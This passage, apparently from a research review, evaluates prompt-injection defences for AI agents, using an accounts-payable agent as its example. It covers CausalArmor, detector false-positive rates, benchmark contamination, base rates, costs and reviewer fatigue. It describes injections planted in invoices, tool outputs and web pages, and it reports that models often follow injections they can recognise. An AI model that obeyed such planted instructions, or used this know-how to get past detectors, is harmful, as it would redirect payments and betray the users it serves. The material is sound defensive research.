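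The agent always works from the original text, because rewriting could lose an invoice number or an amount. The rewritten copy is used only for the check. The whole process uses about twice as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

**CausalArmor.** Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, reduce the cost by checking only actions that could do serious harm, such as sending messages, writing files or running code. For a proposed action *Y* in the full context *C*, they measure the influence of each part *X*:

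`influence of X = [ln P(Y | C) − ln P(Y | C without X)] / number of tokens in Y`

CausalArmor measures how much a part of the context influences an action by removing that part and calculating how far the action's log-probability falls per token. Suppose a payment order is 20 tokens long and has a log-probability of −10 in the full context. Without the clerk's request, the log-probability is −14, so the request's influence is 4 / 20, or 0.2. Without the invoice, it is −50, so the invoice's influence is 40 / 20, or 2. CausalArmor flags a tool output if its influence is greater than the request's influence minus an adjustable margin. With a margin of zero, it flags the invoice.

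A smaller model calculates these figures in one batch, since many commercial models do not provide the necessary probabilities. If CausalArmor flags a tool output, another model removes the instructions from it while trying to keep the facts. CausalArmor also deletes the agent's reasoning from that point on, because it may repeat the attacker's aim, and then lets the agent choose again. It checks only actions on a list of serious ones, so a company has to decide carefully which tools belong on that list.

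Kim and colleagues also give an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds during a task:

`T × M × e^(−(β + γ))`

*T* is the number of steps and *M* the number of malicious actions available. *β* measures how strongly the agent prefers the correct action without outside text, and *γ* measures how far the cleaned text favours the correct action over a malicious one. With 10 steps, 3 malicious actions and *β* + *γ* equal to 8, the limit is about 1 per cent. But the formula assumes cleaning has succeeded, so it offers no guarantee against an injection that CausalArmor fails to flag or remove.

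All three methods treat influence from outside text as suspicious, which is a problem when the user wants the agent to use that text. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) objects that such signals can make legitimate tool use look like an attack. If the clerk tells the agent to pay the attached invoice, the amount and reference number should come from the invoice. Removing the invoice would make the correct payment order far less likely, so CausalArmor could flag a harmless invoice.

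He and colleagues exclude requests that let an outside document fully determine a critical action or value. They removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases from their main test, either for this reason or because the attack affected only text. This would exclude an instruction to pay whatever account appears on an invoice. A clerk may want the invoice to set the amount but not the account, and a single measure of influence over the whole payment order can't separate the two.

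## How well detectors perform on the inputs agents read

A company choosing a detector for its accounts-payable agent needs to know how many attacks the detector would catch and how many harmless invoices it would stop. The true-positive rate is the share of malicious inputs a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. A detector that flags 150 of 200 malicious emails and 30 of 1,000 harmless ones has a true-positive rate of 75 per cent and a false-positive rate of 3 per cent.

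A detector's true-positive and false-positive rates both depend on its threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so a developer can reach almost any true-positive rate by accepting enough false alarms. A claim that a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks means little without the detector's false-positive rate on the same kind of text.

### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

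Developers often report accuracy, which is the share of all test inputs that a detector classifies correctly. They usually measure it on a balanced test set, in which about half the inputs are malicious. Two very different detectors can get the same score on such a set:

| | Malicious emails flagged | Harmless emails flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 490 of 500 | 90 of 500 | 90% |
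| Detector B | 405 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 90% |

Nearly all the emails in a real mailbox are harmless. Detector A would stop 18 per cent of these harmless emails and Detector B only 1 per cent, but the accuracy score does not show this difference.

The F1 score, another common measure, has a similar weakness. It is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and precision, the share of flagged inputs that are malicious. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, so an F1 score from a balanced test doesn't predict the score on a mailbox, where attacks are rare.

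A more useful measure is the true-positive rate, the share of attacks detected, at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. The tester raises the threshold until the detector flags only 1 per cent of the harmless inputs, such as ten of 1,000 harmless emails, then counts the attacks that still score above it. Detectors' true-positive rates are then comparable because they all have the same false-positive rate.

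In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (January 2025) argued for judging detectors by the share of attacks they catch at a low false-positive rate, because few companies would keep running a detector that often interrupts harmless work. They tested Meta's first Prompt Guard on about 24,000 texts, which included chatbot conversations, ordinary tasks for applications, and similar tasks with injections added. At its default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard caught 22.8 per cent of attacks and flagged 2.9 per cent of harmless texts. The researchers had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the false-positive rate down to about 1 per cent, and the detector then caught 12.8 per cent of attacks. Meta had reported that the detector caught 71 per cent at the same false-positive rate on its own test.

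The study also showed that AUC, a popular measure that summarises performance across all thresholds, can be misleading. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Prompt Guard had the best AUC of the existing detectors, at 0.874, compared with 0.765 for PIGuard, but much of its advantage came from thresholds that no company would use. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 20.4 per cent of attacks, more than Prompt Guard.

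Jacob and colleagues trained their own detector, which caught 94.8 per cent of injections at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. It had 8 billion parameters, far more than PIGuard, and a version the size of PIGuard caught 43.2 per cent. They trained and tested on different datasets but added injections to both in the same four basic ways, which probably improved the results. They also chose the thresholds using the test data and later acknowledged that they should have used separate data, since a company has to set its threshold before the real inputs arrive.

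### Fifteen detectors and two judges

The texts in most published tests are prompts or documents. A detector inside an agent has to judge tool outputs, such as database records, lists and short confirmations. In October 2026, Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors on such outputs, along with two language models acting as judges. (This is a different Liu from PIGuard's co-author.)

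Liu collected harmless tool outputs using the solutions that come with AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Each solution lists the tool calls that complete a task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded 339 outputs from 97 tasks. The outputs were harmless because no attacks had been planted in the simulated data.

Liu then placed AgentDojo's ready-made attacks wherever an outsider could write text, ran the same calls again and compared each output with its clean version. Any output that differed was labelled injected. An earlier attempt had searched the outputs for the attack text instead. AgentDojo breaks up long lines when it formats its data, so the search missed every output that carried one common attack and labelled them harmless, which would have counted correct detections as false alarms.

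The main AgentDojo comparison used 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones. Liu repeated the comparison on τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. τ-bench contains no attacks, so Liu added some to product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write. The resulting test had 584 injected outputs and 1,533 harmless ones. The third test used BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and programming answers with injections inserted.

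The two judges were general-purpose models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each received the user's request and one tool output, and judged whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for.

The table gives results for seven of the detectors and both judges. The second column is the share of AgentDojo tasks in which the detector, at its default threshold, flagged at least one harmless output. The other columns give detection at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

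| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
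| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5) | not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama 3.1) | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1 per cent of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. A typical task produces three or four outputs, and one false alarm is enough to stop it, so the detector would have stopped 69.1 per cent of tasks. The detector flagged only 1.2 per cent of ordinary business emails, so a company that tested it on emails alone would not have expected so many false alarms on database records.

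The false alarms had high scores. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short message confirming the change, and PIGuard gave that message a score of 1.00, the highest possible. If PIGuard had been filtering the agent's inputs, the bill would not have been paid.

High scores on harmless text also explain PIGuard's poor detection rate on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1 per cent of the injections but flagged 20.0 per cent of the harmless outputs. Many of those outputs scored as high as the attacks, so raising the threshold enough to pass them also let nearly all the attacks through.

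PIGuard came first on BIPIA and thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. The rank correlation between those two tests across all the detectors was 0.01, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Even between the two agent benchmarks it was only 0.28, which could be chance with so few detectors. False-positive rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. A published test on tool outputs may therefore help a company rule out detectors that raise too many false alarms, but it is a weaker guide to which will catch the most attacks.

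Liu set each 1 per cent threshold using the same harmless outputs that appear in the test, which favours the detectors. On AgentDojo, 1 per cent is only about six outputs, so a few unusual ones can change the result. The margin of error for the Llama judge's 55.3 per cent runs from 26.6 to 75.2 per cent. All the attacks were static, and Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits because an attacker who knew the detector would do better. The simulated tools also return cleaner data than real ones, and the comparison left out commercial detectors available only as online services.

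### What the detectors had learned from

BIPIA suited PIGuard because PIGuard's developers had trained it on similar material. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, including emails and tables with attacks inserted. None contained the specific attacks in Liu's test. But BIPIA's creators had written the training and test attacks in the same way and inserted them in the same kinds of document, so the 95.1 per cent is weak evidence of how well PIGuard performs elsewhere. Practitioners had relied on such scores. According to Liu, Mozilla.ai compared nine open guard models on BIPIA's email and table tasks in November 2025 and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection.

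Liu used a second overlap to examine whether PIGuard missed attacks because their wording was new or because the surrounding text was. The attacks planted in τ-bench came from a collection of 62, and PIGuard's training data contained 53 of these, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8 per cent of those with an unfamiliar one. Only nine attacks were unfamiliar, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that training on an attack's wording helped when the surrounding text was new.

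By contrast, Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs' training data and any of the three benchmarks, though the search covered only exact copies. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and it scored highest on both agent benchmarks. On this evidence, a detector works best on inputs with the same form as its training examples. Liu could examine the training data of only these two detectors, so for the others this remains a plausible explanation. Wolf Defender's high score on AgentDojo deserves some caution because its developers had already tested it on attacks from that benchmark and do not publish their training data.

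The format of a tool output affects false alarms even when its content stays the same. AgentDojo labels each value with a field name, much as an invoice system might label a date or an amount. When Liu removed these labels, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0 to 6.7 per cent, and it caught about as many attacks as before. Sheltron accepts a tag for the source of a text, and changing that tag from "other" to "tool result" cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6 to 4.4 per cent. A company can make such changes at no cost, but they did not make an unsuitable detector effective. Without the field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0 per cent of AgentDojo attacks when its threshold was set for a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

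Giving detectors more information about the task didn't reliably help either. Sheltron can take the user's request as an additional input, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. When Liu supplied the request, Sheltron's detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1 to 9.0 per cent, perhaps because the developers had not trained it on such inputs. The judges made better use of the request but still caught fewer attacks than the best small detectors.

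Almost all the detectors missed most attacks of some types. For example, BIPIA includes injections that ask a model to perform an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93 per cent of them, the first Prompt Guard caught 39 per cent, and no other approach exceeded 20 per cent. The judges were at a disadvantage here because Liu asked them about unwanted actions and told them not to flag ordinary requests between people. A broader question might catch more of these attacks, but would probably raise more false alarms.

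### Injections from live websites

Benchmark attacks may differ from the ones strangers write. BrowseSafe++, the collection of paired web pages that Chen and colleagues used to train BrowseSafe-Guard, is the largest attempt in this literature to test detectors on real injections. It contains pairs built from live websites and 6,488 pairs from an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers.

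Most of the candidate pages did not survive the selection:

| Stage | Live pages remaining |
|---|---|
| Pages flagged by a classifier or matching a suspicious pattern | 1,152,315 |
| After removal of duplicates | 1,092,957 |
| After at least four of six model judgments found an injection | 58,036 |
| After removal of private details and a quality review | 48,092 |
| After a check that the injection appears in every format | 33,561 |
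| After the final review | 32,187 |

The third stage removed about 95 per cent of the pages. An existing classifier had flagged roughly 603,000 of the original candidates, so the three models that voted on the pages must have rejected most of its flags. The collection excludes any injection subtle enough to fool most of these models, which makes the remaining ones easier to detect. GPT-5.5, one of the three, was also among the models later tested. About 37,000 of the injections are explicit orders, and only 398 are in the style the researchers call stealth.

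Chen and colleagues tested sixteen general models and their own detector on 9,175 pairs. Each page came in several formats, including HTML (the code of a web page) and Markdown (a simpler text format that many agents use). The approximate true-positive rates below are calculated from the accuracy and false-positive rates the researchers report.

| Detector | Attacks caught, HTML | Harmless pages flagged, HTML | Attacks caught, Markdown | Harmless pages flagged, Markdown |
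|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 97% | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 77% | 3.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 94% | 7.4% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 score of the general models in every text format, but it flagged about one harmless page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed about a fifth of the attacks. Neither model returned a score, so the balance between false alarms and missed attacks could not be adjusted.

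BrowseSafe-Guard did better than both on HTML. With a stricter threshold, it kept its false-positive rate just under 1 per cent and still caught about 97 per cent of attacks in HTML and 84 per cent in Markdown. But its developers, several of whom work at Perplexity, trained it on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, while the general models had only a written policy to follow. Liu's results on PIGuard suggest how much this kind of training can help. The results don't justify expecting BrowseSafe-Guard to do as well on invoices, particularly since only 1,355 of the pairs are emails and only 183 are checkout pages.

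Each live injection in the collection has a date, so a developer could run a harder test by training a detector on older attacks and testing it on newer ones. The researchers had recorded 481 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal by the end of 2025, and 133 new ones appeared in the first nine months of 2026.

False alarms also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In one test, BrowseSafe-Guard checked pages for an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and replaced any flagged page with a notice. It flagged 6.9 per cent of the clean pages, and the share of tasks the agent completed on clean pages fell from 97.9 to 91.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues also let an attacker revise the injections after each failure, which raised the attack success rate far above that of the original injections.

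Models often follow injections that they can identify, so a model's skill at recognising injections is a poor guide to how it behaves as an agent. Chen and colleagues had models classify pages and also use the same pages in a task. Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on 15.8 per cent of pages, compared with 1.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

In these figures, "followed" includes any movement towards the injected instruction, such as adopting a tone or format that only the attacker had requested. In a separate test on seven agents, the researchers counted only attacks that fully achieved their goal, and the original injections succeeded in 0.5 to 4.0 per cent of tasks. There is still a gap, however, between recognising an injection and resisting it.

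### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Some harmless inputs, such as a bank's warning about fraudulent payment instructions, are harder to classify than ordinary invoices. Li and Liu's NotInject set (2024) measures false alarms on texts of this kind. The table shows their results alongside how well the same models detected attacks from two other collections.

| Model | Harmless NotInject texts flagged | Attacks caught |
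|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

Prompt Guard caught 97.1 per cent of attacks in this test and 22.8 per cent in the PromptShield test. The two tests used different attacks, and in the PromptShield test Jacob and colleagues counted only the verdict "injection", leaving out the model's separate verdict for jailbreaks. Even so, either figure alone would have given a buyer a very wrong idea of the model.

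Newer safety models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for the hardest group, texts with three suspicious words. IBM's Granite flagged 10.6 per cent of them, Qwen3Guard 3.5 per cent and WildGuard 2.7 per cent. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, flagged none. A low figure is less impressive in a model built mainly to find harmful subjects, as Llama Guard 3's results show.

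Training on harmless lookalikes can remove most of these false alarms. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, trained a simple text classifier on attacks against email assistants and on BIPIA. The classifier flagged 65.2 per cent of NotInject texts. After they added NotInject examples to the training data, it flagged 0.6 per cent, and its F1 score on BIPIA fell only from 0.770 to 0.730.

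That improvement may not extend to harmless text from other sources. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on two groups of difficult harmless prompts, one prepared for the test and the other taken from public collections and limited to subjects close to security. Extra training on lookalikes nearly eliminated false alarms in the first group but left many in the second, and adding more of the same examples did not help. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on the standard test but still flagged about a third of the prompts from public collections.

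Adjusting the threshold did not solve this either. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors they had trained themselves. No detector could keep its F1 score at 0.95 or higher while flagging no more than 10 per cent of the difficult public prompts. The lowest rates the detectors could reach at that F1 score were between 22.6 and 27.7 per cent. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so a normal mailbox would produce far fewer.

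*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) attributes such false alarms to detectors' reliance on shortcuts, which can include a text's position, topic or words. A high rate of blocked attacks can hide this reliance, since many test attacks share the surface features that the detector has learned. A detector may block a bank's genuine fraud warning to the accounts-payable agent every time, because the warning's topic and wording resemble those of an attack.

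A detector's false-positive rate also depends on the subject of the application. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) used attacks and harmless requests written for six kinds of assistant, including one for travel and one for Python programming. ProtectAI v2 flagged 27.1 per cent of the harmless Python requests but 82.3 per cent of the harmless travel requests. GPT-4o's false-positive rates varied less, from 2.6 to 13.2 per cent, although it had also written much of the test material.

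Some of the other results in CAPTURE are hard to believe. In five of the six areas, PIGuard missed at least 98 per cent of attacks and flagged at least 98 per cent of harmless requests. Reversing its answers there would make almost all of them correct, so the test may have used the model's labels the wrong way round. Another detector, made by Fmops, flagged nothing in CAPTURE, but Liu found that it flagged every sample of harmless software documentation.

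Kholkar and Ahuja also trained a separate detector for each of three assistants, adding examples from that assistant's subject to general training data. These detectors missed at most 0.2 per cent of attacks and flagged at most 2.1 per cent of harmless requests. These figures are optimistic because the test examples came from the same process as the added training examples. They also cover only direct attacks in a single message, not text hidden in a document such as an invoice. But they support Liu's finding that training a detector on inputs like those it will receive helps.

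### Testing a detector on a company's own data

Since results vary so much between kinds of text, a company has to run its own test. The accounts department can start by recording what its agent's tools return over several months, including emails, invoice text, supplier records and payment confirmations. It should keep each output in the exact format the agent receives. The sample should also include difficult cases, such as fraud warnings, notices of changed bank details and reminders that tell the reader to disregard an earlier invoice.

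Liu could be sure that the simulated outputs were harmless, but a company can't assume this about its own mail. Someone has to read at least the outputs that a detector flags, because a few may be real attacks. Once the sample is clean, a tester can copy it and add test attacks to the fields outsiders can fill in, such as an invoice line, the body of an email or a payment reference. Running the same tool calls on the clean and altered data, as Liu did, shows which outputs contain an attack. The calls should run in a separate environment with no connection to the payment system.

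The attacks should vary in aim and style. If they all bluntly demand a payment, the test won't show whether the detector misses a polite note about office procedure or an instruction to change a summary. The tester should also ask the vendor what data the detector was trained on, and avoid public attack collections that appear in it.

The number of harmless examples limits how precisely a test can measure a detector's false-alarm rate. *PVDetector* (2026) set each detector's threshold on 100 harmless requests typical of the agent's purpose, allowing at most one false alarm, and then measured performance on the rest. Setting the threshold in advance on separate data is sound, but one false alarm in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent. If a detector flags none of 300 harmless outputs, a company can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent,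 provided the sample is representative. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 outputs without a false alarm.

The final test of a detector should use data collected later than the data used to set its threshold. Hashmi and colleagues demonstrate this with LLMail-Inject, a public collection of more than 460,000 attempts to attack an email assistant, gathered in two phases. They trained a model to predict which attempts would get past the assistant's defences. Its F1 score was 0.821 when they mixed the phases and split the attempts at random, but only 0.457 when they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second. A random split puts near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets, whereas a detector in use has to deal with later attacks. The accounts department could set the threshold on emails from January to April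 and test it on those from May and June.

Four results are useful to whoever decides on the purchase: the threshold, the false-positive rate, the share of attacks caught at that threshold, and the share of complete invoice tasks that a false alarm would have stopped. Reporting them separately for emails, scanned invoices and supplier records helps because an average can hide a detector's failure on one type of input. For example, Shire and Kim found that one simple detector's false-positive rate reached 25.2 per cent on legal text while it caught as many attacks as before, which would matter to a department that also handles contracts.

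The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the detector or the format of its data. Even retraining the same model can make an old threshold useless. When Shire and Kim trained one detector five times with different random starting points, the threshold that gave the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

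## What false alarms and misses cost when attacks are rare

Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads 10,000 emails, invoices, supplier records and other tool outputs a day, and 10 of them are malicious. The company's filter catches 80 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless inputs. These numbers are assumptions, though the error rates are close to those of the best detector in Liu's AgentDojo test.

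On an average day, the filter flags 8 of the 10 malicious inputs and misses 2. It also flags 1 per cent of the 9,990 harmless inputs, or about 100. Only 8 of the roughly 108 flagged inputs, about 7 per cent, are malicious.

### The share of flags that are real

The base rate is the share of all inputs that are malicious, here 0.1 per cent. Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate. An input is both malicious and flagged with probability *b* × *t*, and both harmless and flagged with probability (1 − *b*) × *f*. Bayes' rule divides the first of these by the sum of the two:

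`share of flags that are real = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)`

With the numbers above, the share of alerts that are real attacks is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999), or 7.4 per cent. Catching every attack would raise it only to 9.1 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent, with detection still at 80 per cent, would raise it to about 44 per cent. When attacks are this rare, the share depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate.

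*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that monitors computers for break-ins. Its example is a hypothetical small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the software detected every intrusion, it could wrongly flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

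Published tests such as BrowseSafe++, in which half the pages contain an attack, tend to hide the problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of systems that look for signs of attack in an agent's record of tool calls. In test sets that also included harmless examples, 16 to 86 per cent of the examples were malicious or abnormal, and no evaluation varied that share.

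Abbasi and colleagues calculated how several detectors would perform if 2 per cent of an agent's sessions were attacks, 20 times the rate in the accounts-payable example. One simple detector had a fairly good AUC of 0.879, but only 7.6 per cent of its alerts would be real attacks. For AlignmentCheck, the judge from Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit, the share would be 9.6 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark when it ran on an open Llama model. When it ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share would be 32 per cent on AgentDojo but only 5.4 per cent on a second benchmark.

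The share of alerts that are real also depends on the kind of harmless input. The simple detector's 7.6 per cent came from a test in which 27 per cent of the harmless sessions were deliberately difficult. It would be 11.7 per cent with only ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9 per cent with only difficult ones. An accounts department that receives many fraud warnings and changes of bank details should therefore expect a smaller share of real alerts than one that receives mostly routine invoices.

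### How false alarms add up over a task

An agent may need many tool outputs to finish one task, and a single false alarm can stop it. If a filter wrongly flags each harmless output with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, it passes all *n* outputs of a task with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The share of harmless tasks it stops is therefore:

`1 − (1 − f)^n`

A filter with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent has about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of raising at least one false alarm in a task with 20 safe tool outputs, if its errors are independent. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 2 per cent.

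Real errors are rarely independent. If every task had either 20 false alarms or none, the filter would stop only 1 per cent of tasks. If no task had more than one, it would stop 20 per cent. Assuming independence gives a figure near the top of this range, so the formula usually overstates the number of tasks stopped.

Liu's results allow a rough check. The harmless AgentDojo tasks produced about 3.5 outputs each, and the third column below applies the formula to that average.

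| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped, by the formula | Tasks stopped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |

The first Prompt Guard flagged the most outputs of the three but stopped the fewest tasks, which suggests its false alarms clustered in the same tasks. Part of the gap comes from using an average, because the tasks differ in length.

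When false alarms cluster on similar inputs, fewer tasks are interrupted overall, but the same people are affected repeatedly. If one supplier's invoice template triggers the detector, most tasks run smoothly, but that supplier never gets paid on time. Running the check again won't help, since the detector will normally give the same text the same score.

The damage from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the flag. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions, where a false alarm causes one retry. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. The software stops the agent and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

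That classifier works in two stages. The quick first stage blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower second stage, which re-examines only flagged actions, cut this to 0.4 per cent. If each task had 20 checked actions and errors were independent, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm would fall from 83 to 8 per cent. But in a test of 52 real cases, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

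### When a flag is worth a review

Whether a filter with so many false alarms is worth running depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, and suppose an input has probability *p* of being malicious. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Passing it is a mistake only if it is malicious, so the expected cost of passing is *p* × *M*. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*, which rearranges to:

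`flag when p > F / (F + M)`

Suppose a clerk's review costs 5 dollars and a payment to a thief costs 5,000. The company should then review any input whose chance of being malicious is above a cut-off of 5 / 5,005, or about 0.1 per cent. The flagged inputs in the example have a 7.4 per cent chance on average, far above the cut-off. Those the filter passes have a chance of about 0.02 per cent, which is below it.

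The daily costs show the same thing, assuming that the clerk recognises every attack and that every miss leads to a loss.

| Policy | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Review everything | $49,950 | $0 | $49,950 |
| Use the filter, 1% false alarms | $500 | $10,000 | $10,500 |

More than nine in ten of the filter's flags are false alarms, but it still saves almost 40,000 dollars a day. If the agent resisted nine out of ten of the injections it read, a miss would cost 500 dollars on average and the cut-off would rise to about 1 per cent, still well below 7.4 per cent.

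The detector's score differs from the probability in the rule. If a detector is trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, its scores suit a setting where half of all inputs are malicious. Even if the scores are accurate in that setting, a score of 0.9 means only that the text is nine times as likely to appear among attacks as among harmless texts. If 0.1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the probability that this text is malicious is about 0.9 per cent. Many detectors' scores are inaccurate even when half of inputs are malicious, so a company would do better to choose the threshold from measured error rates.

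An organization can compare two thresholds by weighing the extra attacks that the lower one catches against the extra false alarms it raises. The detector built by Jacob and colleagues caught 94.8 per cent of attacks at a 1 per cent false-positive rate and 65.3 per cent at 0.1 per cent. In the accounts-payable example, the lower threshold, which has the 1 per cent false-positive rate, would add about 90 false alarms a day, costing 450 dollars, and prevent about three more losses, worth almost 15,000 dollars.

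The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on the action. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests that confirming a high-value transfer by phone may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls. The paper also notes that checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate among the inputs checked, which increases the share of flags that are real. The accounts department could use a lower threshold for flagging invoices with new bank details than for other invoices.

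### When the base rate is unknown

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of a company's invoices and emails that contain injections. Axelsson called his own base rates subjective, and Abbasi and colleagues took the lower end of their range from the size of their test set. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends calculating results for a range of plausible base rates, as here for a filter that catches 80 per cent of attacks:

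| Malicious inputs per 10,000 | Flags that are real, 1% false alarms | Flags that are real, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 89% |
| 10 | 7% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 7% |

*PhreshPhish* (2025) found the same pattern in detectors of phishing websites. Every detector performed worse as the share of phishing sites in the test fell from 5 per cent towards 0.05 per cent.

A company can't work out its base rate by counting flags. The filter in the example flags 1.08 per cent of inputs, and false alarms account for 1 percentage point of that. If the company believed its false-positive rate was 0.9 per cent, it would estimate more than twice the true number of attacks. It would do better to have someone check which flags are real attacks, then divide the number confirmed by the detection rate. With 8 confirmed attacks and a detection rate of 80 per cent, the estimate would be 10 attacks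 in total. This method still misses any type of attack that the detector rarely catches.

The decision to run a filter needs much less precision. It pays for its false alarms as long as the attacks it catches would have cost more, which means a base rate above roughly:

`(f × F) / (t × M)`

With the costs above, the filter breaks even at one malicious input in 80,000, or about one every eight days. It would stop being worthwhile only if the company had overestimated its base rate by more than a factor of 80. The company needs a more accurate estimate than that to decide how many people should review the alerts.

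### Reviewers who stop reading

All these costs hold only if a clerk recognises an attack when the filter flags it. Axelsson doubted this in 1999, because he thought a security officer who received mostly false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate. This problem is now called alert fatigue and has a large literature. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) drew on 119 publications and other records about screening security alerts and reducing the fatigue they cause.

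The largest experiment on AI agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent that asked permission for its commands. In each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

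Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to promote a classifier that replaces the requests and that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, so an accounts clerk with real money at stake might be more careful. But if the clerk did no better than the testers, he or she would stop only about one of the 8 flagged attacks each day, and the daily cost would rise from 10,500 to about 45,000 dollars.

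Reviewer fatigue can also change which threshold is best. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges a certain number of alerts perfectly, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further alert, down to a floor of 20 per cent. When that number was 50, sending the reviewer every action let through 39 per cent of the dangerous actions, while sending only 72 per cent of actions let through 22 per cent of the dangerous ones. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents and no human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue.

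The same assumption, with a capacity of 25 alerts a day, reverses the earlier comparison between the two thresholds for Jacob's detector:

| False-positive rate | Alerts per day | Daily cost, clerk never tires | Daily cost, clerk tires after 25 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 109 | $3,100 | $25,500 |
| 0.1% | 17 | $17,400 | $17,400 |

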